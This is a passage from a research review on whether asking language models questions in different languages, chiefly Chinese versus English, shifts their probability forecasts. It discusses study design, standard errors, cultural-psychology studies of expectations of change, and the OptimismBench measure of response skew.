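Questions in Chinese are often about China, so it is easy to confuse the effect of the language with that of the country. Researchers can avoid this by asking about each country in each language. Suppose a model's average forecast for a set of English questions is 30% for Brazil and 40% for China. If the averages for the Chinese versions are 45% and 55%, Chinese raises the forecasts by 15 points for both countries. If they are 31% and 55%, Chinese still raises the forecasts for China by 15 points, but those for Brazil by only 1 point.

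*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used part of this design, testing eight of the 20 combinations of four country settings and five languages. It paired Hindi with India and Swahili with Kenya, so it cannot show whether Hindi would also change answers about Kenya.

The user's country is a separate factor from language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) added a sentence such as "I am from India" to prompts in English and in the local language. Comparing those two prompts shows the effect of language when both include the user's country.

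Testing every combination of factors soon requires a very large number of runs. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) varied eight features of a political questionnaire, including 14 languages, which gave up to 134,400 combinations. The study tested 300 of them for each version of each model, chosen so that every language came up about 21 times. Language, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answers all markedly influenced the results. A sample like this can estimate the average effect of each feature, but it cannot reliably show how every pair of features interacts.

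### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose a model's forecasts for one question typically fall about 8 points from their average from run to run (a standard deviation of 8 points). The average of ten runs then has a standard error (its own typical error) of 8/√10 ≈ 2.5 points. The difference between the English and Chinese averages includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √(8²/10 + 8²/10) ≈ 3.6 points.

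If the averages are 40% in English and 45% in Chinese, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 5 ± 1.96 × 3.6, or about −2 to 12 points, so chance alone could easily produce the gap. The Brazil example had only one run in each language, which gives a standard error of 11.3 points. Chance would still rarely produce a gap of 30 points, but a difference in wording could.

Real models differ in how much their forecasts vary between runs. In Fezzi's study, the median standard deviation was about 2 points for every model. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports an average of 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 over five runs of a full forecasting system. Both figures are below the invented 8 points, but a median can hide extreme cases. In six runs on 150 trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials. A forecast that is 0 half the time and 100 the other half has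 a standard deviation of 50 points, so with ten runs per language, the gap between languages would have a standard error of about 22 points.

### More questions or more runs

A precise result for one question is weak evidence about other questions, since Chinese might raise a forecast about interest rates and lower one about an election. Suppose the true gaps, meaning the averages over unlimited runs, have a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. If noise from using only ten runs per language has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the measured gaps have a standard deviation of √(10² + 3.6²) ≈ 10.6 points. The average gap over 100 questions then has a standard error of 10.6/√100 ≈ 1.1 points, so an average gap of 5 points would be strong evidence that the true average is not zero.

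The table shows the standard error for other ways of dividing up the work.

| Questions | Runs per question in each language | Total answers | Standard error of the average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 800 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 800 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 0.8 |

With 100 runs on each of four questions, a researcher can measure those four gaps precisely. But the gaps still vary by about 10 points from question to question, so the standard error of the average gap is about 10/√4 = 5 points. More runs of the same questions cannot reduce it. A researcher who treated the 400 pairs of answers as 400 separate questions would report a standard error of about 0.8 points instead.

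Many runs on four questions are still useful to someone who cares only about those four, and the standard error for that purpose is about 0.6. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Estimates for the wider range need wider confidence intervals.

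Experiments with real tests mostly favour adding questions over repeating the same ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls on a multiple-choice test. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added questions first and then new wordings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a stronger case for repetition. When two models were compared on the same questions, variation between repeated answers was usually larger than variation between questions, so averaging several answers to each question helped a great deal. The table fits both findings, since with 100 questions, four runs are clearly better than one, but ten are hardly better than four.

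These figures also depend on asking the same questions in both languages. Forecasts vary from question to question because some events are more likely than others. If that variation has a standard deviation of 30 points, using 100 questions in English and a different 100 in Chinese would raise the standard error from 1.1 points to about 4.3.

Two common features of a study can make the true error larger than 1.1:

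- **Related questions.** Five questions about the same rate decision may all have nearly the same gap. If the 100 questions form 20 such groups, and the true gap is identical within each group, the standard error rises to about 2.3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests. Paraphrases raise the same problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six wordings of most questions but counted each question, with all its wordings, as one unit.
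- **Shared instructions.** Every Chinese prompt may contain the same translated instructions. Suppose the choice of translation typically moves all the Chinese forecasts by 3 points in one direction. The standard error is then about 3.2 points, and adding questions cannot bring it below 3. Dividing the questions among four independent translations of the instructions would lower it to about 1.8.

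Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the researcher compares two sets of answers from the same model under the same conditions. Here, the researcher would split the English runs in half and calculate the "language gap" between the halves. If the result is clearly different from zero, something is wrong with the method.

### Two studies of political answers

Two studies from 2026 used some of these methods. They asked models for political opinions and votes, so their results are not evidence about forecasts.

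Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. They ran the official English, Spanish and French versions four times each. They then repeated the test with new machine translations into Spanish and French. They also reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by machine-translating it into German and back.

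The table shows some of the changes in economic score when the model answers in Spanish or French instead of English. A positive number means a move to the right.

| Model and language | Official version | New translation | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French | +4.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-3.5, Spanish | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, French | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
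| Qwen-2.5, Spanish | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 |

Levy Yeyati and colleagues had found 13 differences between languages that did not depend on a few particular statements, and 12 of them remained with the new translations. Rewording the statements changed the results more. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, while Qwen-2.5 gained a shift to the left. This may be partly because the English answers also moved. For four of the five models, the English economic score rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points, about as much as many of the gaps between languages.

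The study is therefore good evidence that these models' answers differ between languages, but much weaker evidence of the size, or even the direction, of any particular difference. It used only one rewording per language, so it also cannot show how much scores typically vary with wording.

The models also moved in different directions. On the official version, Spanish moved GPT-3.5 to the right and Mistral Large to the left by similar amounts, so an average of the two would have suggested that language hardly mattered.

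*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the Swiss referendum study, has a different strength because it used the government's information texts on 48 real votes. Its questions were therefore concrete, and official versions already existed in all four languages.

Its consistency figures, 97.9% of votes for GPT-5.4 and 50.0% for Mistral, do not isolate the effect of language. The votes took place between 2021 and 2026, and GPT-5.4's German answers also matched the actual result 97.9% of the time. If the model had memorized the results, it could give the same answer in every language even if its assessments of the proposals varied. Mistral answered Yes to 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions that Mistral declined to answer. Counting those as No would lower the 82% to about 48%, still far above the German figure.

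The study also asked each question only once, at temperature 0, which hides cases where two answers were almost equally likely. The vote's title stayed in German in every prompt, which may have made the answers more alike across languages than they would be for a real user. A forecasting study could avoid these problems with new questions, repeated runs, fully translated prompts and a separate count of refusals.

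### When no difference appears

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. Suppose the measured gap averages 1.5 points. With 100 questions and a standard error of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 3.7 points. With four questions and a standard error of 5, it runs from about −8 to 11. Neither result is significant, but only the first rules out a true average gap of 5 points.

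To show that a model makes nearly the same forecasts on average in two languages, the researcher has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter. The first result shows that the average gap is small enough if the limit is 5 points, but not if it is 3, because the true gap could be as large as 3.7.

The Swiss study shows how easily a small sample can miss an effect. It tested whether models' German and French answers differed most on the votes that divided German- and French-speaking Switzerland, and found no significant correlation. But with 48 votes, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. In the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 at first showed no clear difference between any of the languages, but after the rewording, its Spanish answers were clearly to the left of its English ones.

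Language can make a difference even when the average gap is precisely estimated at zero, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the Swiss study, the model Command A changed its answer between languages on 23% of votes but showed no significant difference between any two languages. The study's test compares how often a model switches from Yes to No with how often it switches from No to Yes, so equal numbers of each count as no effect.

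Forecasts can also differ between languages on individual questions even when the average gap is zero. If the true gaps average zero but have a standard deviation of 10 points, asking in Chinese still moves a typical user's forecast up or down by about 8 points. The researcher estimates this standard deviation by subtracting the variance due to repeated runs from the variance of the measured gaps and taking the square root: √(10.6² − 3.6²) ≈ 10 points. The same calculation for two English wordings shows how much of that spread would appear without a change of language.

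## Whether models expect more change when asked in Chinese

Cultural psychology predicts that a model will give change a higher probability when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. If that is right, the gap between 30% and 60% for a rate cut in Brazil might be part of a general pattern that users could adjust for. The experiments on this prediction mostly use attitude scales, past survey results, and invented stories about couples and classmates. They can show how a model might approach a forecast, but none scores forecasts of real events.

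### States and trends

A theory of change is an implicit expectation about how things develop. Li-Jun Ji, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, contrasts a linear theory with a cyclical one. If a company has been growing for a long time, someone with a linear theory expects it to keep growing, while someone with a cyclical theory suspects that the growth will soon end.

"Expecting change" can mean expecting a present state to end, such as a couple breaking up, or expecting a trend to reverse, such as a falling rate starting to rise. These expectations can have opposite effects on a forecast. Suppose Brazil's central bank has cut its interest rate at each of its last three meetings. A forecaster who thinks states rarely last will give a high probability to the rate being different in six months, while one who thinks trends tend to reverse will give a low probability to a fourth cut.

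If a model gives a higher probability of a rate cut when asked in Chinese, the meaning therefore depends on the bank's recent decisions. The model is giving more weight to a change if the bank has held its rate steady, and to a reversal if the bank has been raising it. If the bank has been cutting, the model is giving more weight to the trend continuing, which is the opposite of what a cyclical theory predicts. A study that mixed these three kinds of question could find an average gap of zero even if the model always gave reversals a higher probability in Chinese.

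### Students in Michigan and Beijing

In *Culture, Change, and Prediction*, Ji, Nisbett and Su (2001) compared predictions by students at the University of Michigan and Beijing University. They expected the predictions to differ because classical Chinese texts such as the *I Ching* describe extremes as turning into their opposites, whereas most Greek thinkers expected a change to continue along the same path. In their first study, 56 American and 63 Chinese students read four short scenarios and estimated the probability of each outcome.

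| Outcome | Chinese students | American students | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple who have dated for two years at university break up after graduation | 60.46% | 40.43% | 20.0 |
| Two children who fight at kindergarten become lovers one day | 66.48% | 52.89% | 13.6 |
| A man from a poor family who managed to go to college becomes rich | 42.71% | 22.3% | 20.4 |
| A school chess champion of three years loses the next game against his strongest opponent | 52.70% | 29.49% | 23.2 |

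The Chinese students gave higher probabilities in all four cases, by 19 points on average. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a theory of change is only one of the other possible explanations. Every question was about a change, so a group that gave higher percentages to everything would have produced the same results. The students may also have drawn on different facts. The Chinese version used Chinese names, and students in Beijing may have known more couples who broke up at graduation, or more people who had become rich in a fast-growing economy.

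Expecting more change does not always make forecasts more accurate. The scenarios have no outcomes to check the answers against, but very few children who fight at kindergarten later become lovers, so the American average of 53% is far too high and the Chinese average is even further off.

The next two studies were about trends. Ji and colleagues drew 12 graphs of quantities such as world economic growth and the death rate from cancer, each with three points. In one, economic growth was 3.2% in 1995, 2.8% in 1997 and 2.0% in 1999. Forty-eight American and 63 Chinese students gave the probabilities that the next value would be higher, lower or the same. The three probabilities had to add up to 100%, so a general habit of giving high percentages could not affect the result.

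On all 12 graphs, the American students gave a higher probability to the trend continuing than the Chinese students did. The difference was larger when the trend was speeding up, as in the growth example, where a fall of 0.4 points is followed by a fall of 0.8. Ji and colleagues had predicted this because they thought Chinese students would see an extreme development as a sign that the trend would soon turn.

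In the third study, 75 American and 58 Chinese students marked the next two points on the same graphs. Extending the last step of the growth graph in a straight line gives 1.2% and then 0.4%. The American students continued the recent trend in this way, while more of the Chinese students drew at least one reversal. In both studies of trends, the Chinese students were more confident in their predictions.

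Which group forecasts better depends on the quantity. If a quantity varies at random around a fixed level, the fourth value after three rising ones is lower than the third 75% of the time, because it is equally likely to take any of the four places in the ranking and only one is above the third value. If each step is equally likely to be up or down regardless of earlier steps, as is roughly true of share prices, the trend reverses 50% of the time. The trend almost never reverses for the population of a steadily growing city.

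Later experiments came closer to real forecasting. In a 2008 study of share prices, summarized in Queen's University's *Selected Publication Abstracts*, Canadians were more willing than Chinese participants to sell a falling share and to buy a rising one. Experienced investors showed the same difference. In another study, on sport, health and weather, Chinese participants more often predicted regression toward the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow extreme ones. Expecting a reversal usually gives the better forecast for such questions.

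None of these comparisons shows that the Chinese language makes people expect change. The students in Beijing and Michigan differed in nationality and schooling as well as language, and each group came from a single university. A 2004 study in the same collection of abstracts separated language from culture, but it tested how people group objects, not what they predict. Bilingual Chinese participants grouped objects by their relationships more than European Americans did, whether tested in Chinese or English. Those from mainland China and Taiwan did so more in Chinese than in English, but those from Hong Kong and Singapore did not.

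A language model allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can change the language of the question and keep the same model.

### Four questions to GPT-4 and ERNIE

Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang tested this in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025). According to Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 a series of standard measures from cultural psychology. They collected 100 answers per measure in each language and reset the system after every answer. In one task, the models estimated the probability of future events, such as two children who fight at kindergarten becoming lovers as adults. The models consistently gave change a higher probability when asked in Chinese.

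The task seems to have covered states rather than trends. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports that it had only four items, which matches the number of scenarios in the first study by Ji and colleagues, the source of the kindergarten question. *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, an article from MIT Sloan, Jackson Lu's business school, describes the task as estimating the likelihood of change "based on past events", which could refer to states or trends.

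With so few items, the result is weak evidence about other questions, even if each item is repeated many times. The models may also have been familiar with the items. Sun and Wang point out that many questions from established scales are public and probably in the training data. The 2001 paper also reports which nationality gave the higher numbers, so a model could reproduce that finding without applying any theory of change to new cases. Lu, Song and Zhang said they had taken steps against memorization, but Sun and Wang object that they gave no details.

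Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects across their study were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". An effect can be large by those standards without being large in percentage points, because a common measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. Among the students in Michigan and Beijing, the standard deviation of a student's average answer was about 12 points, judging by the published test statistic. A *d* of 0.8, conventionally called large, would be a gap of about 10 points.

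The standard deviation of repeated answers from one model measures only how much the answers vary from run to run. In Fezzi's study of cancer trials, the median standard deviation was about 2 points, so a *d* of 0.8 would be a gap of only 1.6 points. Sun and Wang list the temperature in the original study as 0. If that is right, many of the 100 answers may have been nearly identical, and even a tiny gap could have produced a large *d*. Readers need the gap in percentage points to judge what the language effect would mean for a forecast.

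### Telling the model that it lives in China

Lu, Song and Zhang also tried to change the models' answers without changing the language. When they added the sentence "You are an average person born and living in China" to the English prompts, the English answers moved close to those the models normally gave in Chinese. Dolan reports this for the measures as a whole, not specifically for the questions about change. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) gives the same account of the result.

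The models may treat Chinese as a clue about whose views to express, and the added sentence may provide the same clue in English. Sun and Wang argue instead that if one sentence can remove a tendency, the tendency depends on the context and is not a fixed property of the model. Both explanations fit the result, and under either one a user could get a different answer just by changing the prompt.

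A persona instruction also changes the question from how likely an event is to how likely a typical person in China would say it is, and that person may be wrong. A model that imitated the students in Beijing well would give the kindergarten romance a 66% chance.

Giving a model a nationality can be useful, and MIT Sloan suggests it to American companies that want to learn about Chinese consumers. But the firm with the Brazilian loan wants the most accurate probability of a rate cut, and a persona is a poor way to get it. Even if the persona made the English and Chinese answers agree, the shared forecast might be less accurate.

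### New questions for eight newer models

Sun and Wang tried to repeat the findings with eight newer models, four American and four Chinese. Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote their own. To test the expectation of change, they used 30 short stories about two people, each with a statement about the future of the relationship. The models rated the likelihood of each statement from 1 to 7. The average rating was 0.004 points lower in Chinese than in English (p = 0.917).

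Another of their experiments is at least as relevant to forecasting, although they present it as a replacement for scales that measure collectivism. The models estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that a situation would improve, for example that two people who had disagreed would get on better in time. The estimates were about half a percentage point higher in Chinese, but this difference was not significant either.

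The table shows how far each model's average moved when the language changed from English to Chinese. An asterisk marks a difference with p below 0.05.

| Model | Chance of improvement (percentage points) | Relationship rating (points on the 1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.8 | +0.23* |
| ERNIE 4.5 | +0.8 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 | +1.5* | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +2.5* | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.5 | −0.10 |
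| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.0 | +0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.8 | −0.30* |

These results make it very unlikely that there is a general effect as large as the one among students. The students' gap of 19 percentage points corresponds to about 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, if the steps are equal. The p-value of 0.917 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 points either side of zero. The true interval is somewhat wider because all eight models rated the same 30 stories, but it would have to be many times wider to include 1.2.

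The individual models show no clear pattern. With eight models, one or two may fall below p = 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides this threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.006. In the relationship experiment, only Kimi K2 (p = 0.005) meets the corrected threshold, and its ratings were lower in Chinese. DeepSeek V3 expected slightly more improvement in Chinese but gave slightly lower relationship ratings. But GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, the successors of the two models that Lu, Song and Zhang tested, gave higher values in Chinese in both experiments. Only one of those four differences was significant, though all four match the direction of the original finding.

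Several features of the relationship experiment could have hidden a modest effect:

- **The scale.** One step on a seven-point scale covers about 17 percentage points. A model that moved from 45% to 50% might give the same rating both times, especially at temperature 0.
- **The instructions.** The template that Sun and Wang print tells the models to use only the details in the scenario and to assume nothing about matters such as cultural background. When the details are insufficient, the models should choose the neutral rating. A theory of change matters most when details are scarce, so this instruction may suppress the effect that the experiment is meant to find.
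- **The statements.** Sun and Wang describe each item as a scenario with a "predictive statement". If some statements said that a friendship would last, a stronger expectation of change would lower those ratings and raise others, and the average might not move.

Sun and Wang also required a reason for each rating, to encourage more deliberate answers. But in the example they print, the model writes the score before the reason. Unless the model reasons before it starts to answer, the explanation comes too late to affect the score.

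*Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, declined Sun and Wang's reply, partly because the journal did not see it as a fundamental challenge to the conclusions. The reply does not undermine the result for GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, because Sun and Wang tested neither model. But it seriously challenges the broader idea that asking in Chinese makes language models expect more change.

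Sun and Wang added a theory of change to half of the prompts in the improvement experiment: "People often grow, adapt, and change as time passes." This raised the models' average estimate of the chance of improvement by 16.5 percentage points, about 30 times the average effect of language. The estimate rose in all eight models.

Forecasting prompts often contain a theory of how the world changes. The Metaculus prompt, for example, includes the statement that the world mostly changes slowly. A statement like this could easily outweigh a small effect of language, so a study should test prompts with and without it.

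### Whether a whole style of thinking changes

Lu, Song and Zhang treat the expectation of change as part of a holistic style of thinking, which emphasizes context and relationships. An analytic style focuses more on separate objects and formal rules. If asking a question in Chinese switched a model to a holistic style, the model's answers to other tasks should change too.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave eight tasks to American and Chinese models in both languages. They used GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 for text and two other models for images. Each model did each of its tasks 100 times in each language, at temperature 1. None of the tasks involved predicting the future course of a state or trend, so the results are evidence only about the supposed style of thinking.

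One result matched the prediction. The models read a story about a worker who kept arriving late and rated possible causes. In Chinese, they rated collective causes slightly higher (3.05 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale) and individual causes slightly lower (4.68 against 4.74). The lower rating for individual causes came from ERNIE, while GPT-4o showed no significant change.

When describing a scene, the models mentioned more objects in English (10.90 on average) than in Chinese (10.06), even though people from East Asia tend to mention more of the background.

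In a third task, the models chose which two of three things belonged together. For example, given a seagull, the sky and a dog, they could pair the seagull with the sky because the two are related, or with the dog because both are animals. The average score for relational pairs was almost the same in both languages, 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. But ERNIE scored lower in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78), the reverse of the pattern among bilinguals from mainland China. GPT-4o's scores, inferred from the averages, rose from about 7.3 in English to 8.9 in Chinese, which offset ERNIE's drop.

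Models can also give higher ratings in one language regardless of the question. Hu and colleagues asked the models how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. In studies of people, Americans give higher ratings to excited states and Chinese participants to calm ones. The models rated both kinds of emotion higher in English. In a study that asks only about the probability of change, researchers could mistake a similar tendency for a belief about how things change.

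Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not switch between cultures as bilingual people can, and they call the mixture "machine culture". Their results give little support to the idea that Chinese prompts turn on a single holistic style. When asked in Chinese, a model may give more weight to circumstances in explaining behaviour and still expect no more change than it does in English.

### How models handle real reversals

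Invented stories have no correct answers, so they cannot show whether a model expects too much or too little change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared models with a record of real change, the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust several times over more than two decades. Researchers use the answers to place each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression.

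Daryani and colleagues asked four models from 2026 to estimate how adults in 40 countries had answered survey questions in particular years. They then compared how each model's estimates changed over time with how the survey answers changed. All the prompts used the same English instructions, so the study does not test the effect of prompt language. It also does not test forecasts, because the survey years run from 1999 to 2023.

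The models usually predicted that countries would move in the right general direction, but not far enough. For the ten countries that had moved steadily one way, the typical predicted distance ranged from 45% of the real distance for Claude Opus 4.8 to 68% for Qwen3.6-Plus. For the four countries that had hardly changed, all the models predicted more movement than the survey showed.

Reversals were harder for the models to reproduce. India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe had clearly changed course, which gave the four models 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. Daryani and colleagues counted a success if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right time and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. The models succeeded four times. Claude Opus 4.8's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150 degrees at the right point but covered only 19% of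 the distance.

These results resemble a linear theory of change, in which societies gradually become more secular and more concerned with self-expression. But they can also arise from sensible guessing. If a model has learned the general trend but not a particular country's history, its best estimate for that country will be close to the trend. Such estimates usually overstate change in stable countries, understate it in fast-changing ones and smooth out reversals.

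In a forecast, the same caution can be correct, because nobody knows in advance which countries will change course. A stronger expectation of reversal in Chinese would make models' forecasts more accurate if they gave reversals too low a probability in English, but less accurate if their English forecasts were already well calibrated.

### The graph test in two languages

We found no study that gives models the graphs of Ji and colleagues in both English and Chinese. The experiment would be fairly simple to run, and it would distinguish expecting a trend to reverse from a general tendency to give high percentages.

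A researcher could start with 100 real time series, such as unemployment, inflation and crop yields in different countries. Each prompt would name the country, give the last three values and ask about the next one, which nobody has published yet. The English and Chinese versions would use the same digits, dates and countries. The model would give probabilities that the next value will be higher, lower or the same. The definition of "the same" should not depend on the translator.

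Half of the series should be rising and half falling, so that a reversal means "lower" for the rising series and "higher" for the falling ones. The table uses invented probabilities of a reversal to show why this matters.

| Series so far | English | Chinese, if the model expects more reversals | Chinese, if the model favours "higher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Falling | 30% | 40% | 40% |
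| Average | 30% | 40% | 30% |

If all the series were falling, the two Chinese columns would look identical. Including rising series as well cancels out a preference for the word "higher" but not a real expectation of reversal.

Questions about whether a situation will last need a similar check. The model could be asked in some prompts whether a minister will leave office by a certain date, and in others whether the minister will still be in office on that date. If asking in Chinese raises the probability of leaving and lowers the probability of staying, the model is forecasting more change. If it raises both, the model is giving higher probabilities in general.

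The researcher could then add a persona to some of the prompts in each language, such as an average person living in China or the United States. Suppose asking in Chinese raises the model's probability of a reversal by 10 points without a persona, but the gap disappears when both prompts describe the same person. That would suggest that the model treated the language as a clue about whose views to express. If the gap remained, it would have to have another cause, such as differences in the facts the model recalls in each language.

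Another set of prompts should include a sentence such as "Trends often reverse". If this sentence barely changes the forecasts, the test is probably too insensitive to detect a difference between languages. If it moves them by 15 points and the language moves them by 1, the researcher can conclude that language has little effect by comparison.

When the next values come out, the researcher can also check which language the model forecast better in. Suppose the model gives reversals a 30% chance in English and a 40% chance in Chinese. If 45% of the series reverse, the expected Brier score is better by 0.02 in Chinese. If only 25% reverse, it is better by 0.02 in English. The result could also depend on the type of series. For example, the Chinese forecasts might be better for crop yields, which vary with the weather from year to year, and the English forecasts for slow trends such as population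 ageing.

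## Probabilities and stated confidence across languages

A model may give higher percentages in one language than in another, regardless of the question. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested for this by asking 17 models about opposite outcomes in six languages. The scenarios are invented, so the results show whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other but not whether they are accurate. Other studies compare how sure a model sounds with how often it is right, mostly on exam questions.

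### Asking about success and failure separately

The main test has 60 short scenarios on topics such as exams, shops, exercise routines and public policies. They avoid dates and named institutions, and Cho and Koshiyama wrote them so that a reasonable estimate could fall anywhere between 20% and 80%. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material before a final exam, but some topics still feel less familiar than others. Cho and Koshiyama ask for the probability that the student passes in one prompt and the probability that the student does not pass in a separate prompt.

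Skew compares the first answer with the probability of success that the second answer implies:

Skew = *P*(success) − (100 − *P*(failure)).

GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. This pair was unusual for GPT-5.4, whose average Skew in English was +10.0 over all the scenarios.

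Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. These names are misleading because the formula can also be written as *P*(success) + *P*(failure) − 100, so raising every answer about failure by 10 points changes Skew exactly as much as raising every answer about success by 10 points. In a smaller set of English runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave success an average probability of 49.8% and failure 56.4%. Its Skew of about +6 counts as optimistic, even though it gave failure the higher average probability.

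Skew measures a tendency to give high or low percentages to whatever the question asks about, which makes it useful for comparing languages. If a model's Skew is 10 points higher in Chinese than in English, its Chinese answers are on average 5 points higher per question.

As a control, Cho and Koshiyama used 15 questions with a known probability, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model gave the correct number, so its Skew was zero. The mismatch appears only when a model has to estimate a probability, as it does in most forecasts.

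### Seventeen models in six languages

Cho and Koshiyama translated the instructions and the scenarios into Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The table shows the Skew of six models and the average for all 17.

| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | +9.6 | +15.0 | +20.1 | +15.6 | +17.0 | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | +14.0 | +15.4 | +14.6 | +13.4 | +15.0 |
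| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +7.2 | +10.3 | +15.4 | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | +11.2 | +11.5 | +9.0 | +10.3 | +11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | −5.7 | −6.9 | −4.2 | −5.4 | −5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | −8.7 | −8.5 | −8.2 | −7.8 | −9.1 |
| Average of all 17 | +6.7 | +7.5 | +7.4 | +6.5 | +8.1 | +8.0 |

Skew depends much more on the model than on the language. Its standard deviation is 7.2 points across models within one language, and 1.5 points across languages within one model. Cho and Koshiyama give the ratio as 4.7. This is a ratio of standard deviations, although their abstract calls it a ratio of variances, which would be about 22.

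The averages in the bottom row range from +6.5 to +8.1. The paper's text gives a lower range, +5.0 to +6.4, but the bottom row matches the results for the individual models. The average difference between English and Chinese is only 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.9, so there is no sign that models in general give higher percentages in Chinese.

Individual models' Skew can still change a great deal between languages. It was higher in Chinese than in English for ten models and lower for seven, with an average absolute change of 2.9 points. Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, but Mistral Small rose from +9.6 to +20.1, so its Chinese probabilities for success and failure add up to about 120% on average. Llama 3.3 fell from +13.1 to +7.2. Chance is unlikely to explain either of these larger changes, because both Chinese values fall outside the 95% confidence intervals for the English results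 (+6.6 to +12.6 for Mistral Small and +10.6 to +15.6 for Llama).

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that a model whose post-training has reduced its Skew also varies less between languages. Their evidence is that the four models with the largest Skew vary more than the four most stable models. But the most stable models vary little by definition, so this comparison doesn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 is a counterexample, because its Skew is about twice as far from zero as Opus 4.6's, but it varies about as little between languages.

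### Why a stable Skew is not enough

A model can have the same Skew in every language and still give different forecasts. Suppose it gives success 60% and failure 40% in English, and success 70% and failure 30% in Chinese. Both pairs add up to 100%, so the Skew is zero in both languages, but the forecasts of success differ by 10 points. A trader could make a guaranteed profit of 0.011 from that difference, which is just enough for the two forecasts to count as inconsistent under the threshold that Paleka and colleagues use.

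Differences in translation can produce this pattern. In another experiment, Cho and Koshiyama added either an encouraging or a discouraging sentence to the scenarios. With the encouraging sentence, GPT-5.4's estimates were 20.5 points higher than with the discouraging one, and Sonnet 4.6's were 25.8 points higher. A translation that made the student sound slightly less prepared would probably lower a model's estimate of the chance of passing and raise its estimate of the chance of failing, and these changes would largely cancel out in the Skew.

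The researcher can recover the forecast by averaging the stated probability of success and the one implied by the answer about failure. For GPT-5.4 and the student, this gives (72 + 80) / 2 = 76%. If the model adds the same amount to both answers, the average does not change.

Cho and Koshiyama report the separate probabilities for six models in English. Skew ranges from −7.7 for Sonnet 4.6 to +13.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, but the average forecast of success calculated from these probabilities is between 46% and 51% for all six models. The models therefore differ mainly in how high a percentage they give to either outcome.

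The same calculation in the other languages would show whether the forecasts themselves change, but the paper gives the necessary separate probabilities only for English. Cho and Koshiyama say they have released the benchmark and all the responses, but in August 2026 the *OptimismBench* page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, listed no linked dataset. So the published results don't show whether the models give the student the same chance of passing in English and in Chinese.

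### How post-training changes Skew

To find out where Skew comes from, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models, which have had only pre-training, with their post-trained chat versions. They tested only in English.

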